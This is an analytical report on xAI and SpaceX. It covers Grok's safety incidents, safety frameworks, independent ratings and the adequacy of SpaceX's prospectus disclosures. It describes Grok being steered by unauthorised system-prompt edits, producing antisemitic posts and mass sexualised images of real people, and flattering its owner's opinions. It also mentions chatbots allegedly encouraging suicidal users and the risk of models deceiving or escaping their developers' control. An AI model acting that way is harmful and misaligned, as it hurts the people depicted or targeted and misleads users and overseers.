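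Most of the money now comes from the rental business. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported third-quarter AI revenue of $7.56 billion, almost three times the second-quarter figure and above the $5.25 billion from Starlink and related services. By then SpaceX had renamed the segment "Super Intelligence". The whole company made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, and Starlink and related services earned $2.37 billion of it. Rockets and AI together therefore made roughly $420 million, so the AI segment had probably stopped losing money or nearly stopped.

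SpaceX is investing far more than its profits in the business. Boucher (2026), in *SpaceX Q3 2026*, reported that the company would raise capital spending from $19.6 billion in the third quarter to between $35 billion and $40 billion in the fourth. In August, Johnsen had forecast that revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by December, mainly because of cloud contracts. That rate requires revenue of about $8.3 billion a month, compared with a monthly average of $4.9 billion in the third quarter.

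These results weaken any suggestion that xAI was bound to hurt SpaceX. The coalition still has reason to ask about safety, because it wanted a safety and governance plan if xAI kept developing frontier models, and xAI has. Musk's forecast that AI may soon be able to do any digital task also makes the request more pressing, since a model that capable could do far more harm than Grok has so far. Nobody on the August call mentioned the letter or AI safety. Musk did discuss safety when a shareholder asked about landing people on the Moon, and said that Starship would have to fly many times before it carried anyone.

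## xAI's safety record compared with other developers

Hedley's claim that xAI has the worst safety practices "nearly across the board" is mostly right when xAI is compared with the three rivals he named. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave xAI lower grades than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in all six areas it graded. However, xAI has published more about its safety work since the letter, and it was already more open than OpenAI and Google about the instructions it gives its chatbot. Hedley's other claim, that xAI has had far more incidents than its market share would explain, is harder to settle because the companies have had such different kinds of failures.

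### The "white genocide" replies

On 14 May 2025, Grok started telling X users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about something else, such as a baseball player's salary. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had often made similar claims.

xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. Edser, in *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk*, quotes the company's explanation that "an unauthorised modification" had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish its system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without a review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

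xAI had given a similar explanation in February 2025, when users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company blamed an employee who had not asked for approval. Twice in three months, then, one person had been able to change what Grok told millions of people without anyone else checking. Software companies commonly require a second person to approve far less important changes.

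The replies embarrassed xAI but caused it little legal trouble. They also led it to publish some of its system prompts, which it still does. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic does too, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not. Unlike xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI also publish a fuller description of how their models should behave.

### The "MechaHitler" posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game villain. xAI deleted posts and apologised "for the horrific behavior many experienced" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

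The company traced the posts to a code update that had been live for 16 hours. The update restored old instructions telling Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, some of which were extremist. Musk put more of the blame on users, saying that Grok had been too eager to please and that people had manipulated it with leading prompts. Both accounts can be true, but xAI had written the instructions that made the manipulation easy, and it fixed the problem by removing them.

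xAI released its next model, Grok 4, the following day and soon found related faults in it. When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the internet and found the MechaHitler meme. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said and tried to agree. xAI changed the prompt within days and published the new wording. The response was fast, but "What do you think?" is such an ordinary question that basic testing before release should have exposed the problem.

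A Turkish court ordered a block on some Grok posts that had insulted President Erdoğan, and Poland's digital affairs minister said he would report xAI to the European Commission. Less than a week after the posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. It made similar deals with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. An investor looking only at that month would have seen little sign that offensive output costs an AI company money.

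### The sexualised images

That changed at the end of December 2025, just after X added a button that let users edit any picture on the site with Grok without the poster's permission. Users could also reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly beneath her post. Many did, and some of the photographs were of children.

In January 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images on X over 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period, used an AI tool to identify the sexualised ones, and scaled up the results.

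The figure for children implies that the sample contained only about 100 such images. Sampling error alone means the true number could be between roughly 18,000 and 28,000, and mistakes in judging people's ages add further uncertainty.

The figure of 3 million depends mainly on the Center's definition, which covered photorealistic images of people in swimwear, underwear or similarly revealing clothes. The Center did not examine users' requests or the original pictures, so its total includes some invented people, consenting adults and photographs that were already revealing. The New York Times separately estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Both estimates are far above the "thousands" in WIRED's summary of the letter.

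Grok produced millions of shocking pictures in under two weeks, probably because xAI offered an image editor on a public social network without enough protection for the people in the photographs. Musk said that Grok refused illegal requests and that any failures came from users who had tricked it, but trickery is unlikely to explain so many pictures.

xAI restricted the feature in stages. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which critics called charging for abuse. On 14 January it said it had blocked all users on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Reuters reporters tested Grok after that and still got sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in their first round. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same requests. This is the most direct comparison available, and xAI did much worse than its rivals.

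Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), citing poor age checks and failures in content moderation. The assessment covered the mobile app, the website and the Grok account on X. In 2025 the group gave Meta AI the same rating but rated Claude's risk as minimal.

Governments responded much more forcefully than they had to the earlier incidents:

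- **Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines** blocked Grok in January and restored access within weeks, after xAI gave assurances.
- **Britain's** communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January.
- **The European Commission** opened one on 26 January under the EU's law on online platforms.
- **French prosecutors**, who were already investigating X, widened their inquiry and searched its Paris offices in February.
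- **California's** attorney general opened an investigation and ordered xAI to stop producing the images.

At least 37 US attorneys general wrote to xAI, most of them in a joint letter dated 23 January. The signatories asked xAI to make sure Grok could no longer create such images, to remove those already online, and to let X users decide whether Grok could edit their posts.

By April, the clearest results were the temporary blocks and changes to Grok. SpaceX wrote in its draft prospectus that agencies were still "actively investigating", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access*.

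### The safety framework

xAI promised to write a safety framework at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, along with the other leading developers. The deadline was the next summit, in February 2025. xAI met it only with a draft, which covered unspecified future models, and said it would finish within about three months. In May The Midas Project, which later signed the letter to SpaceX's investors, pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline. The finished version, from xAI (2025), is dated 20 August 2025.

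The August framework's one real strength was its numerical limits. For example, Grok was to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the dangerous requests in xAI's tests. Most developers describe their limits only in words, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed one.

The limit for loss of control was much less convincing. xAI used the MASK test, which checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure, and required Grok to lie less than half the time. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the framework would do very little to reduce risk and suggested that xAI was not thinking seriously about catastrophes. A commenter added that lying under pressure on such a test has almost nothing to do with whether a model might escape human control. Even if the test is useful, the pass mark is hard to defend, because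 a model could lie 49% of the time and still meet it.

xAI has replaced the framework since. xAI (2025) issued a new version on 31 December, the day before a California law began requiring large developers to publish one. The current version, from xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026 and also draws on the EU's code of practice for AI developers. It covers four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation.

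In this version xAI commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year and says it will release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It also describes AI-assisted cyberattacks as a core risk, which partly answers the coalition's complaint that xAI had no detailed plan for them. But the section on acceptable risk gives no figures, so outsiders cannot check xAI's decision. Many of the other promises are optional, such as the statement that xAI "may" shut a system down in an emergency.

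The Future of Life Institute collected its evidence before this version appeared. Its reviewers found some useful threat analysis in the earlier framework, but nobody with clear authority to make decisions. They called the limits "effectively non-binding".

They found weaknesses in rivals' frameworks too. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's safety advisers, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release if top executives wanted it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the largest companies had weakened important commitments. The Institute said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. It did not name xAI, but xAI had promised less in the first place.

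### Safety reports on new models

AI developers usually publish a report called a model card or system card when they release a major model. The report describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it for dangers and what the tests found.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one. Nolan pointed out that the company had committed in Seoul to being transparent about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advised xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. The card appeared on 20 August, six weeks after the model. Google and OpenAI had also released models before their safety reports that year, so xAI's delay was unusual mainly because it had published no such report for any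 earlier Grok model either.

xAI has published model cards much more regularly since then. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) came out in November, and its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) followed in April, before the coalition wrote its letter. The Grok 4.6 card is dated 12 August 2026, the day the model went on sale in the EU, according to SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026).

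SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is detailed enough to be useful. xAI measured what the model could do with its safeguards switched off, then tested the safeguards separately. It also gave an unrestricted version to outside evaluators, who confirmed its findings about hacking ability. xAI reported some results that were worse than Grok 4.5's, which makes the better ones easier to believe. On one standard set of harmful requests, for example, the share that Grok answered rose from 1.5% to 3.9%.

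Grok's best result needs more caution because xAI designed the test, HackerBench, and may have built its safeguards with similar requests in mind. xAI also had to correct the results five days after publishing them. Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the harmful or ambiguous hacking requests, compared with 22.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 25.0% for GPT-5.5 and 35.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused none of the harmless requests. Deutscher (2026) reported in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that xAI announced in September that Grok 4.7 had set a record on HackerBench and on a test of dangerous biology requests.

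None of this shows whether xAI has fixed its image generator, because Grok 4.6 produces only text and its perfect child safety score covers only written answers. xAI also released the model first to programmers and office users, and planned to add it to X and the consumer app later. xAI's most thorough safety report therefore covered a product that few of the people behind the incidents would have used.

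### Safety staff and the Kim lawsuit

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who looked at evidence up to 3 June, found no sign of "a meaningful safety team". Five months earlier, The Washington Post had put the team at "two or three" people. xAI writes on its *Trust & Safety* page that it actively hires safety researchers, but gives no number.

The reviewers may have missed some safety staff. The Institute sends each company a survey that includes nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams, and 2026 was the first year xAI did not return it. If xAI had a respectable safety team, it could easily have said so in the survey. But a missing response is weaker evidence than a headcount, and xAI must have had someone to run the tests in its model cards.

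Devin Kim's lawsuit, filed in a California state court on 9 June, offers an insider's account. Kim joined xAI in 2024 as one of its early employees and was soon promoted to a leadership position. Claims Journal reported his allegations:

- He repeatedly complained that xAI was neglecting safety, particularly with Grok, and that this "virtually guaranteed" it would break the law.
- Musk expected proper safety testing, but Kim's supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored that and rejected Kim's proposals.
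- Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give the company's leaders a presentation on AI safety.

These are one side's claims in a dispute over money, and neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately responded. If they are true, they support the coalition's view that the incidents had a common cause, because Kim was at xAI during both the "white genocide" and "MechaHitler" episodes. They would also make the outlook a little better than the coalition feared, because Kim blames Ba more than Musk, and Ba left xAI in February 2026.

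Kim now leads the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Hendrycks, defended xAI's testing of Grok 4. Hendrycks's defence and Kim's complaint can both be right, because a company can test a model for dangerous abilities and still do little about what it finds.

### The independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest recent comparison of AI developers' safety practices. The Institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, using company documents, press reports, test results and the survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas against fixed standards, so every company could have received an A. Not every expert graded every area. The Institute averaged the grades in each area, then averaged the areas to give each company an overall score out of 4.3.

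| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | F (0.65) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D |

No company did well on "existential safety," which refers to plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's. xAI is far behind the three leaders on most of the other measures.

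Hedley's claim is weaker if "frontier developers" includes more companies. DeepSeek and Mistral scored below xAI overall. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored slightly above xAI overall but did worse on risk assessment and safety frameworks, partly because neither had published a framework.

One of the seven graders, Sneha Revanur, is the founder and president of Encode, which signed the letter. Her organisation is publicly campaigning about one of the companies she graded, which is plainly a conflict of interest, although the Institute says it chose experts without any. This probably made little difference to xAI's position. With seven graders, one person could lower a company's score by at most about 0.6 points, and xAI was almost 1.4 points behind Google DeepMind. One grader would have more influence in areas that fewer people graded, but would still need to give extreme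 marks in most of them to account for the gap.

A more serious problem is that the Institute relies mainly on what companies make public, and it acknowledges that it can't always distinguish poor safety work from poor disclosure. A secretive company with good practices would get a bad grade, so the grades are a better measure of what investors can verify than of what happens inside xAI.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) ranked xAI fourth, with a D and a score of 1.17. xAI has since fallen to seventh. The sexualised images don't readily explain the drop, because xAI already had an F for current harms in December, before the worst of them. Its letter grades fell in governance, information sharing, risk assessment and safety frameworks. xAI did not return the survey, which counted against it directly under information sharing and left the graders with less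 evidence in other areas.

xAI has not published a detailed response. When reporters asked about the December grades, they received the message "Legacy media lies", apparently an automatic reply, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Musk himself was an early supporter of the Institute, which makes it harder to dismiss the organisation as a long-standing opponent.

### Testing before release

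The coalition gave xAI credit for its government testing agreement. Such testing is a useful safeguard because government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks and do not profit from a release. But the agreement does little to set xAI apart, since Google and Microsoft made similar ones at about the same time, and OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to government testing in August 2024.

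Outside testing is patchy across the industry. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found almost no truly independent checks on any company's safety evaluations, and some developers pay the outsiders who test their models. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using one model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. xAI's rivals do more testing than xAI and describe their testing better, but investors in any of these companies still rely heavily on the company's own account.

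### Rivals' failures and the question of market share

User numbers give a rough measure of market share. Grok had 117 million monthly users in March 2026. OpenAI had reported about 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February, and Google had reported more than 750 million monthly users of its Gemini app. Grok therefore had at most about 7% of the three products' combined users. Its true share was probably lower, because ChatGPT has more monthly users than weekly ones.

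Hedley's claim that xAI's share of incidents exceeds its market share is easily true for sexualised images of real people. Grok produced millions of them, while ChatGPT and Gemini refused the requests Reuters tried. No rival had an episode like MechaHitler in the same period.

The comparison changes once it includes other kinds of harm. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed their relatives' suicidal thoughts. In a March 2026 case against Google, the plaintiffs allege that Gemini told a user to stage a "mass casualty attack". The Institute's reviewers also criticised Anthropic over a reported link between its technology and a US strike on a school in Iran that killed many children. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the system.

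Courts have not decided most of these claims, and a company with eight times as many users will probably face more lawsuits even if its product is no more dangerous. But a death is worse than an offensive post, and counting incidents would treat them alike. The evidence shows that xAI had far more than its share of one serious kind of harm, but not that Grok did more harm per user overall.

Regulatory attention is also less one-sided than Hedley suggested. In June 2026, within days of Claude Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the company with the best safety grades, to suspend the model on national security grounds. Officials were worried about what such a powerful model could do. Good safety practices may reduce the risk of lawsuits over abusive content, but they will not necessarily prevent the government from restricting a very capable model.

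### Offensive content and catastrophic risk

The incidents that made Grok notorious involved hateful, abusive or illegal content. Many AI safety researchers worry more about catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or acting beyond its developers' control. A developer's poor record on harmful content is only weak evidence about its handling of catastrophic risks.

The safeguards against sexualised images are largely separate from those against help with weapons. The first include filters on the image generator and rules about editing photographs, while the second include specialist tests and training the model to refuse certain scientific requests. A company can therefore offer a rude, permissive chatbot and still be strict about pathogens. In xAI's own tests, Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous request about biological and chemical weapons.

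Those refusals matter because the model is capable enough to be dangerous. With its safeguards off, Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on a test of practical virology problems. The test's designers found that expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. On a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities, Grok 4.6 scored 79.7%, compared with 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In each incident, xAI learned from the public what a change to its products had caused, and then repaired the damage. The "white genocide" replies followed a change to a prompt, the MechaHitler posts followed a code update, and the flood of images followed X's addition of an editing button. Making repairs afterward can work for offensive posts, which xAI can delete, but it would not help after a model had helped someone release a virus.

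xAI also looks too relaxed about models that can do AI research. Such a model might help build more capable successors faster than people can check them. The Institute's reviewers listed the lack of any test results on this ability among the "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessments. xAI has since published some in the Grok 4.6 card, which reports how well the model speeds up AI software and does other research tasks. On one of the tests, Grok beat both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. But xAI presents these scores among the model's useful capabilities, separately from its safety results.

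## What the prospectus disclosed and what the law required

SpaceX told investors a good deal about the legal trouble Grok had already caused but very little about how xAI tries to prevent more. That was probably enough to satisfy securities law on the scandals themselves, because the law requires a company to disclose important risks but not to publish a plan for managing them. SpaceX's legal position was weaker on the departure of xAI's co-founders.

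### The warnings about Grok

During the roadshow, investors had the amendment of 3 June, in which SpaceX described the risks to its business in about 30 pages. SpaceX wrote that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes gave users more flexibility but carried "heightened risks", including explicit content, misinformation and "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". It warned that advertisers might leave, that some countries or business partners might limit Grok's distribution, and that new laws could force it to restrict or withdraw the modes.

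It then described trouble that had already begun. Regulators and law enforcement agencies in the United States and abroad were investigating allegations that people had used its AI products to make explicit images without consent, or sexualised content involving children. Plaintiffs had filed proposed class actions over the same allegations. SpaceX also said that it had lost access to certain markets in the past, and gave details of two inquiries:

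- Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a large-scale inquiry in February 2026 into whether the AI segment had broken European privacy law. It concerns Grok's use of Europeans' personal data on X, including children's.
- The US Federal Trade Commission asked xAI and other large technology companies how they had judged the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers.

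The Irish inquiry could end in a fine. The American one is a study of several companies and does not accuse any of them of breaking the law.

Ofcom, the European Commission, the French prosecutors and California's attorney general were all investigating X or Grok, but SpaceX did not name them in these risk factors and referred readers to its separate account of legal proceedings. An investor who read only the risk factors would have known that there were several investigations, but not how many or which were the most serious.

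Some other warnings attracted less attention. SpaceX said Apple and Google could remove its apps from their stores if Grok or X broke the stores' content rules. It also wrote that outsiders had already used its AI technologies for improper purposes, and gave a long list of examples, including cyberattacks and targeted phishing, without making clear which had happened. It named the EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York among the laws that could raise its costs or delay new products.

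In its business risk factors, SpaceX did not mention biological or chemical weapons or the danger of an AI system escaping its developers' control. The phrase "loss of control" appears once, and refers to a rocket returning over populated land. Yet xAI had considered losing control of AI serious enough to set a limit for it in its safety framework the year before. A prospectus can cover such matters elsewhere, such as in its description of the business, but investors look for dangers in the risk factors.

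SpaceX gave a clear example of how trouble can spread between Musk's companies. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets in the country because of alleged violations by X, which SpaceX did not own at the time. SpaceX warned that something similar could happen again. The coalition had argued that xAI's problems would become SpaceX's, and this episode supports that argument better than anything the press quoted from the letter.

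### The money set aside for lawsuits

Complaints about Grok's sexualised images account for only part of the $530 million litigation reserve. The December figure covers these complaints even though most of them came in January. This may be because Grok had begun producing the images in late December. Companies can update their year-end accounts for information that arrives before they finish them, if it concerns something that had already happened by year-end.

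The reserve is also a poor guide to the worst case. If a company expects a loss within a range, and no figure in the range is more likely than the others, American accounting rules require it to record the lowest. Losses it considers possible but not probable may appear only in the notes to its accounts.

By August the reserve had fallen by a third, to $354 million, according to SpaceX's first quarterly report as a public company (MLex, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*, 2026). A reserve shrinks when a company pays a settlement or expects to lose less, so the fall does not show that Grok had become less of a legal risk.

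### How the warnings changed from draft to draft

SpaceX did not add its main warnings about Grok in response to the coalition. Its statement that it had lost access to markets was already in the draft that Reuters saw in April. Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now* quoted the passage about "Spicy" and "Unhinged" from the first public filing, and the coalition's letter came too late to influence that filing.

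SpaceX did change other passages. By 3 June it was warning that renting computing capacity to Anthropic while building its own models could make it harder to decide who gets that capacity. SpaceX must have added this warning after March, because the lease did not exist then. National Law Review found that SpaceX also revised its user figures, its risk factors and the expected lifetimes of some AI equipment between the first draft and the public filing. Those lifetimes affect profit because a company that expects its chips to last longer deducts less of their cost each year.

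SpaceX also seems to have split one long risk factor in two. The June amendment refers readers to a warning about the regulation of "Our AI products, X platform, and Starlink services", but no risk factor has that heading. One covers AI and X, and another covers Starlink. The reference is probably left over from an earlier draft.

SpaceX's *Confidential Draft Submission No. 2 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 7 May, warned that the company's estimates of market size might be inaccurate. By the amendment of 1 June, SpaceX had extended the heading of that warning to cover "our ability to capture such markets". The addition is useful to anyone relying on the $26.5 trillion estimate for AI. It came at about the time of the letter, but the coalition is not known to have asked for it.

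### The coalition's requests and SpaceX's risk factors

SpaceX gave a partial answer to three of the coalition's four requests in its business risk factors, and almost nothing on the fourth.

| Request | What SpaceX wrote | What is missing from the risk factors |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether xAI will keep developing frontier models | It expects the cost of frontier models to keep rising and is investing heavily in computing for its own AI, but may change its strategy | A clear statement of intent, or the share of computing reserved for Grok |
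| Publish a safety and governance plan | It devotes "significant resources" to developing, testing and maintaining its AI | What it tests for, how many people do the testing, and who can stop a release |
| Disclose the full record of safety incidents | It faces investigations and lawsuits over sexualised images, has lost access to markets, and knows of past misuse | Dates, numbers and causes, and any mention of the "white genocide" or "MechaHitler" episodes |
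| Project what future models will be able to do | Models may stop improving as fast with more computing and data | Any forecast of dangerous abilities |

SpaceX has a fair excuse for leaving a safety plan out of the prospectus's risk factors. SEC staff often tell companies to remove reassuring language from risk factors, because a warning followed by a list of precautions no longer reads as a warning. SpaceX could still have described its safety work in another section or told investors where to find xAI's published framework.

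### What California already required xAI to publish

xAI already had a legal duty that overlapped with the coalition's request for a plan. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. SpaceX's 2025 revenue was $18.7 billion, so xAI met the revenue threshold after the merger.

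A developer that meets both conditions must:

- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessment and the part that outside testers played;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days;
- send the same office regular summaries of the risks from models that it uses internally.

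The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from certain causes, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

An investor in June could therefore read xAI's framework and model cards without help from SpaceX. But the law sets few requirements for how good a framework has to be. A developer that breaks a strict limit it set for itself can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives developers a reason to promise very little. The optional wording in much of xAI's current framework is what one would expect from that incentive.

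The law would not have produced the incident record the coalition wanted either. Critical incidents include deaths or injuries caused by stolen or uncontrolled models, and models that deceive their developers in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe. Offensive posts and sexualised images do not qualify. Developers send incident reports to the state, which keeps them confidential and publishes only anonymised summaries. New York's law has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, but it too focuses on severe harm.

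### When a risk is important enough to disclose

In securities law, a fact is "material" if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, meaning that it would significantly change the "total mix" of information available. The Supreme Court set this usual test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what a company had told shareholders before they voted on a takeover.

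The Court rejected a looser test that would have covered anything a shareholder *might* find important. It feared that companies would protect themselves by burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". A record of every safety incident at xAI, down to each rude reply, could have that effect, but a short account of the serious incidents would not.

The Supreme Court addressed uncertain events in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), in which a company had publicly denied merger talks that were under way. It held that whether such an event is material depends on how likely it is and how large its effect would be, compared with the company's activities as a whole. An unlikely danger can therefore be material if its effect would be large enough.

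Weighing probability against magnitude, as *Basic* requires, helps the coalition with catastrophic risks. If an AI disaster had a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying half of SpaceX's value, the expected loss at the offer price would be about $885 million, more than the whole litigation reserve. But courts do not apply *Basic* as a formula, and nobody has a reliable figure for the probability. A judge might well call the danger speculative because the experts who worry about it disagree on the odds by more than a factor of ten.

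SpaceX's size makes it harder to judge whether smaller losses matter to investors. The $530 million reserve was about 0.03% of the company's value at the offer price, but about a fifth of its 2025 operating loss. A long-term investor could reasonably ignore it, but it would matter to an investor who wanted to know when SpaceX would make a profit.

The "total mix" also includes what the press has already reported. By June, anyone following SpaceX could have read about the images, the investigations and the Washington Post's estimate of two or three safety staff. SpaceX could argue that repeating these facts in the prospectus would not have changed the mix. That argument is good for the images but weaker for the staffing figure, because investors could doubt a newspaper's estimate and the company could have settled the matter in one sentence.

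### Past events described as possibilities

The SEC's rule on risk factors, Item 105 of Regulation S-K, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares risky. The company must explain how each factor affects it and avoid generic warnings that could apply to any business. Warning that something "may" happen is a problem if it has already happened.

The main remedy for buyers in a share offering is Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. They can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or left out one that the rules required or that readers needed in order not to be misled. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company cannot.

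Judges have long been hostile to warnings that something might happen when it already has. In a 1981 case about the prospectus for a Texas racetrack, a federal appeals court wrote that warning of a possible event is "prudent" but that calling an event merely possible after it has occurred is "deceit". That court's decisions still bind federal courts in Texas, where SpaceX is based.

More recent cases involved technology companies. Facebook had warned investors that someone might misuse its users' data, although it knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so. Facebook's best argument was that sensible readers take a risk factor as a statement about the future and infer nothing from it about the past. In 2023, an appeals court allowed a shareholder lawsuit to proceed. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding whether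 such a warning can mislead investors, so courts in different parts of the country can still disagree.

SpaceX cautioned that it mentioned past events "by way of example only", and it can cite that caution in reply to anyone who assumed that "may" meant an event had not yet happened.

A general disclaimer is unlikely to protect SpaceX much. If one general sentence were enough, any company could avoid liability by describing its worst disasters as possibilities. Courts usually expect a caution to be specific before they let it offset a misleading statement. The Securities Act also voids any term that would make investors give up their rights under it, which suggests that a judge would be reluctant to let a disclaimer have the same effect.

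SpaceX hardly needs the disclaimer for the sexualised images. Its passage on "Spicy" mode refers only to "potential" nonconsensual imagery, which would look bad on its own. But the next paragraph describes existing investigations and lawsuits over such images, and a court would read the two together.

The claim that SpaceX devotes "significant resources" to developing, testing and maintaining its AI is easier to challenge. If xAI had only two or three safety staff, a reader could have greatly overestimated its testing. SpaceX would answer that the sentence covers all its AI work, on which it was spending billions, and that "significant" is too vague to be false. It would probably win, though investors would learn nothing about safety from the sentence.

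A late lawsuit could also have mattered. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reported Devin Kim's suit, which he filed six days after the June amendment and two days before the registration statement took effect. Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stood when it took effect, so SpaceX could not ignore the case just because it came after the amendment. One employee's claim for damages was almost certainly too small to be material, but Kim's allegation that managers had ignored repeated warnings about Grok was more important. SpaceX had little time to find out whether it was true.

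### Why SpaceX would avoid forecasts

SpaceX's best reply to the coalition is that a careful lawyer would advise against including the requested capability projections in the prospectus. Since 1995, federal law has protected public companies from many lawsuits over incorrect forecasts if the forecasts came with meaningful warnings, but Congress excluded initial public offerings from that protection. If the prospectus had wrongly predicted what Grok 5 would be able to do, disappointed buyers could have sued, and SpaceX could not have relied on the 1995 law.

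SpaceX would have had legal defences if a forecast had proved wrong. An older SEC rule protects many forecasts that a company makes in good faith and on a reasonable basis, including those in a registration statement, and courts often excuse predictions that come with specific warnings. SpaceX also accepted the legal risk when a forecast helped it sell shares, publishing an estimate of a $26.5 trillion market for AI and a date for its first computing satellites.

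The reply also doesn't cover the coalition's other requests. An incident record concerns the past, and a safety plan describes what a company does now. Whether xAI meant to keep building frontier models concerns the future, but SpaceX could truthfully have stated its present intention and said that it might change.

### The departed co-founders and the value of xAI's assets

On 16 June, four days after trading began, SOC Investment Group complained to the SEC that SpaceX had left out important facts about xAI. SOC, which advises pension funds affiliated with trade unions, owned no SpaceX shares and had already criticised the company's governance. According to Bloomberg Government, its two main points were that SpaceX had not disclosed that most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March, and had not discussed whether xAI's assets had lost value as a result.

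SOC also noted that the prospectus omitted a March post in which Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had just sold xAI to the company for $250 billion, and his opinion that it needed rebuilding would matter a great deal to anyone buying shares.

In the June amendment, SpaceX wrote that it had made "changes in personnel" at its AI segment and had not finished putting a management team in place. It warned that the segment "may" experience "leadership turnover" and "employee attrition", which was the closest it came to describing a past event as a possibility. Elsewhere it said that "continued turnover" could hurt morale. A careful reader could infer that people had been leaving, but not that most of the founders had left within two months of the merger.

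SpaceX still has a defence, because Musk had written publicly about the rebuilding and the press had covered the departures. Both were arguably part of the "total mix" of information available to investors. SOC had a stronger case that the disclosure was poor than that it cost investors money.

SpaceX's accounting for the merger weakens the complaint about asset values. When a company buys an independent business, it records what it bought at current value, and it records any amount it paid above the value of the identifiable assets as goodwill. It must later test the goodwill for impairment, a fall in value large enough to require a write-down. The loss of key staff can prompt a test.

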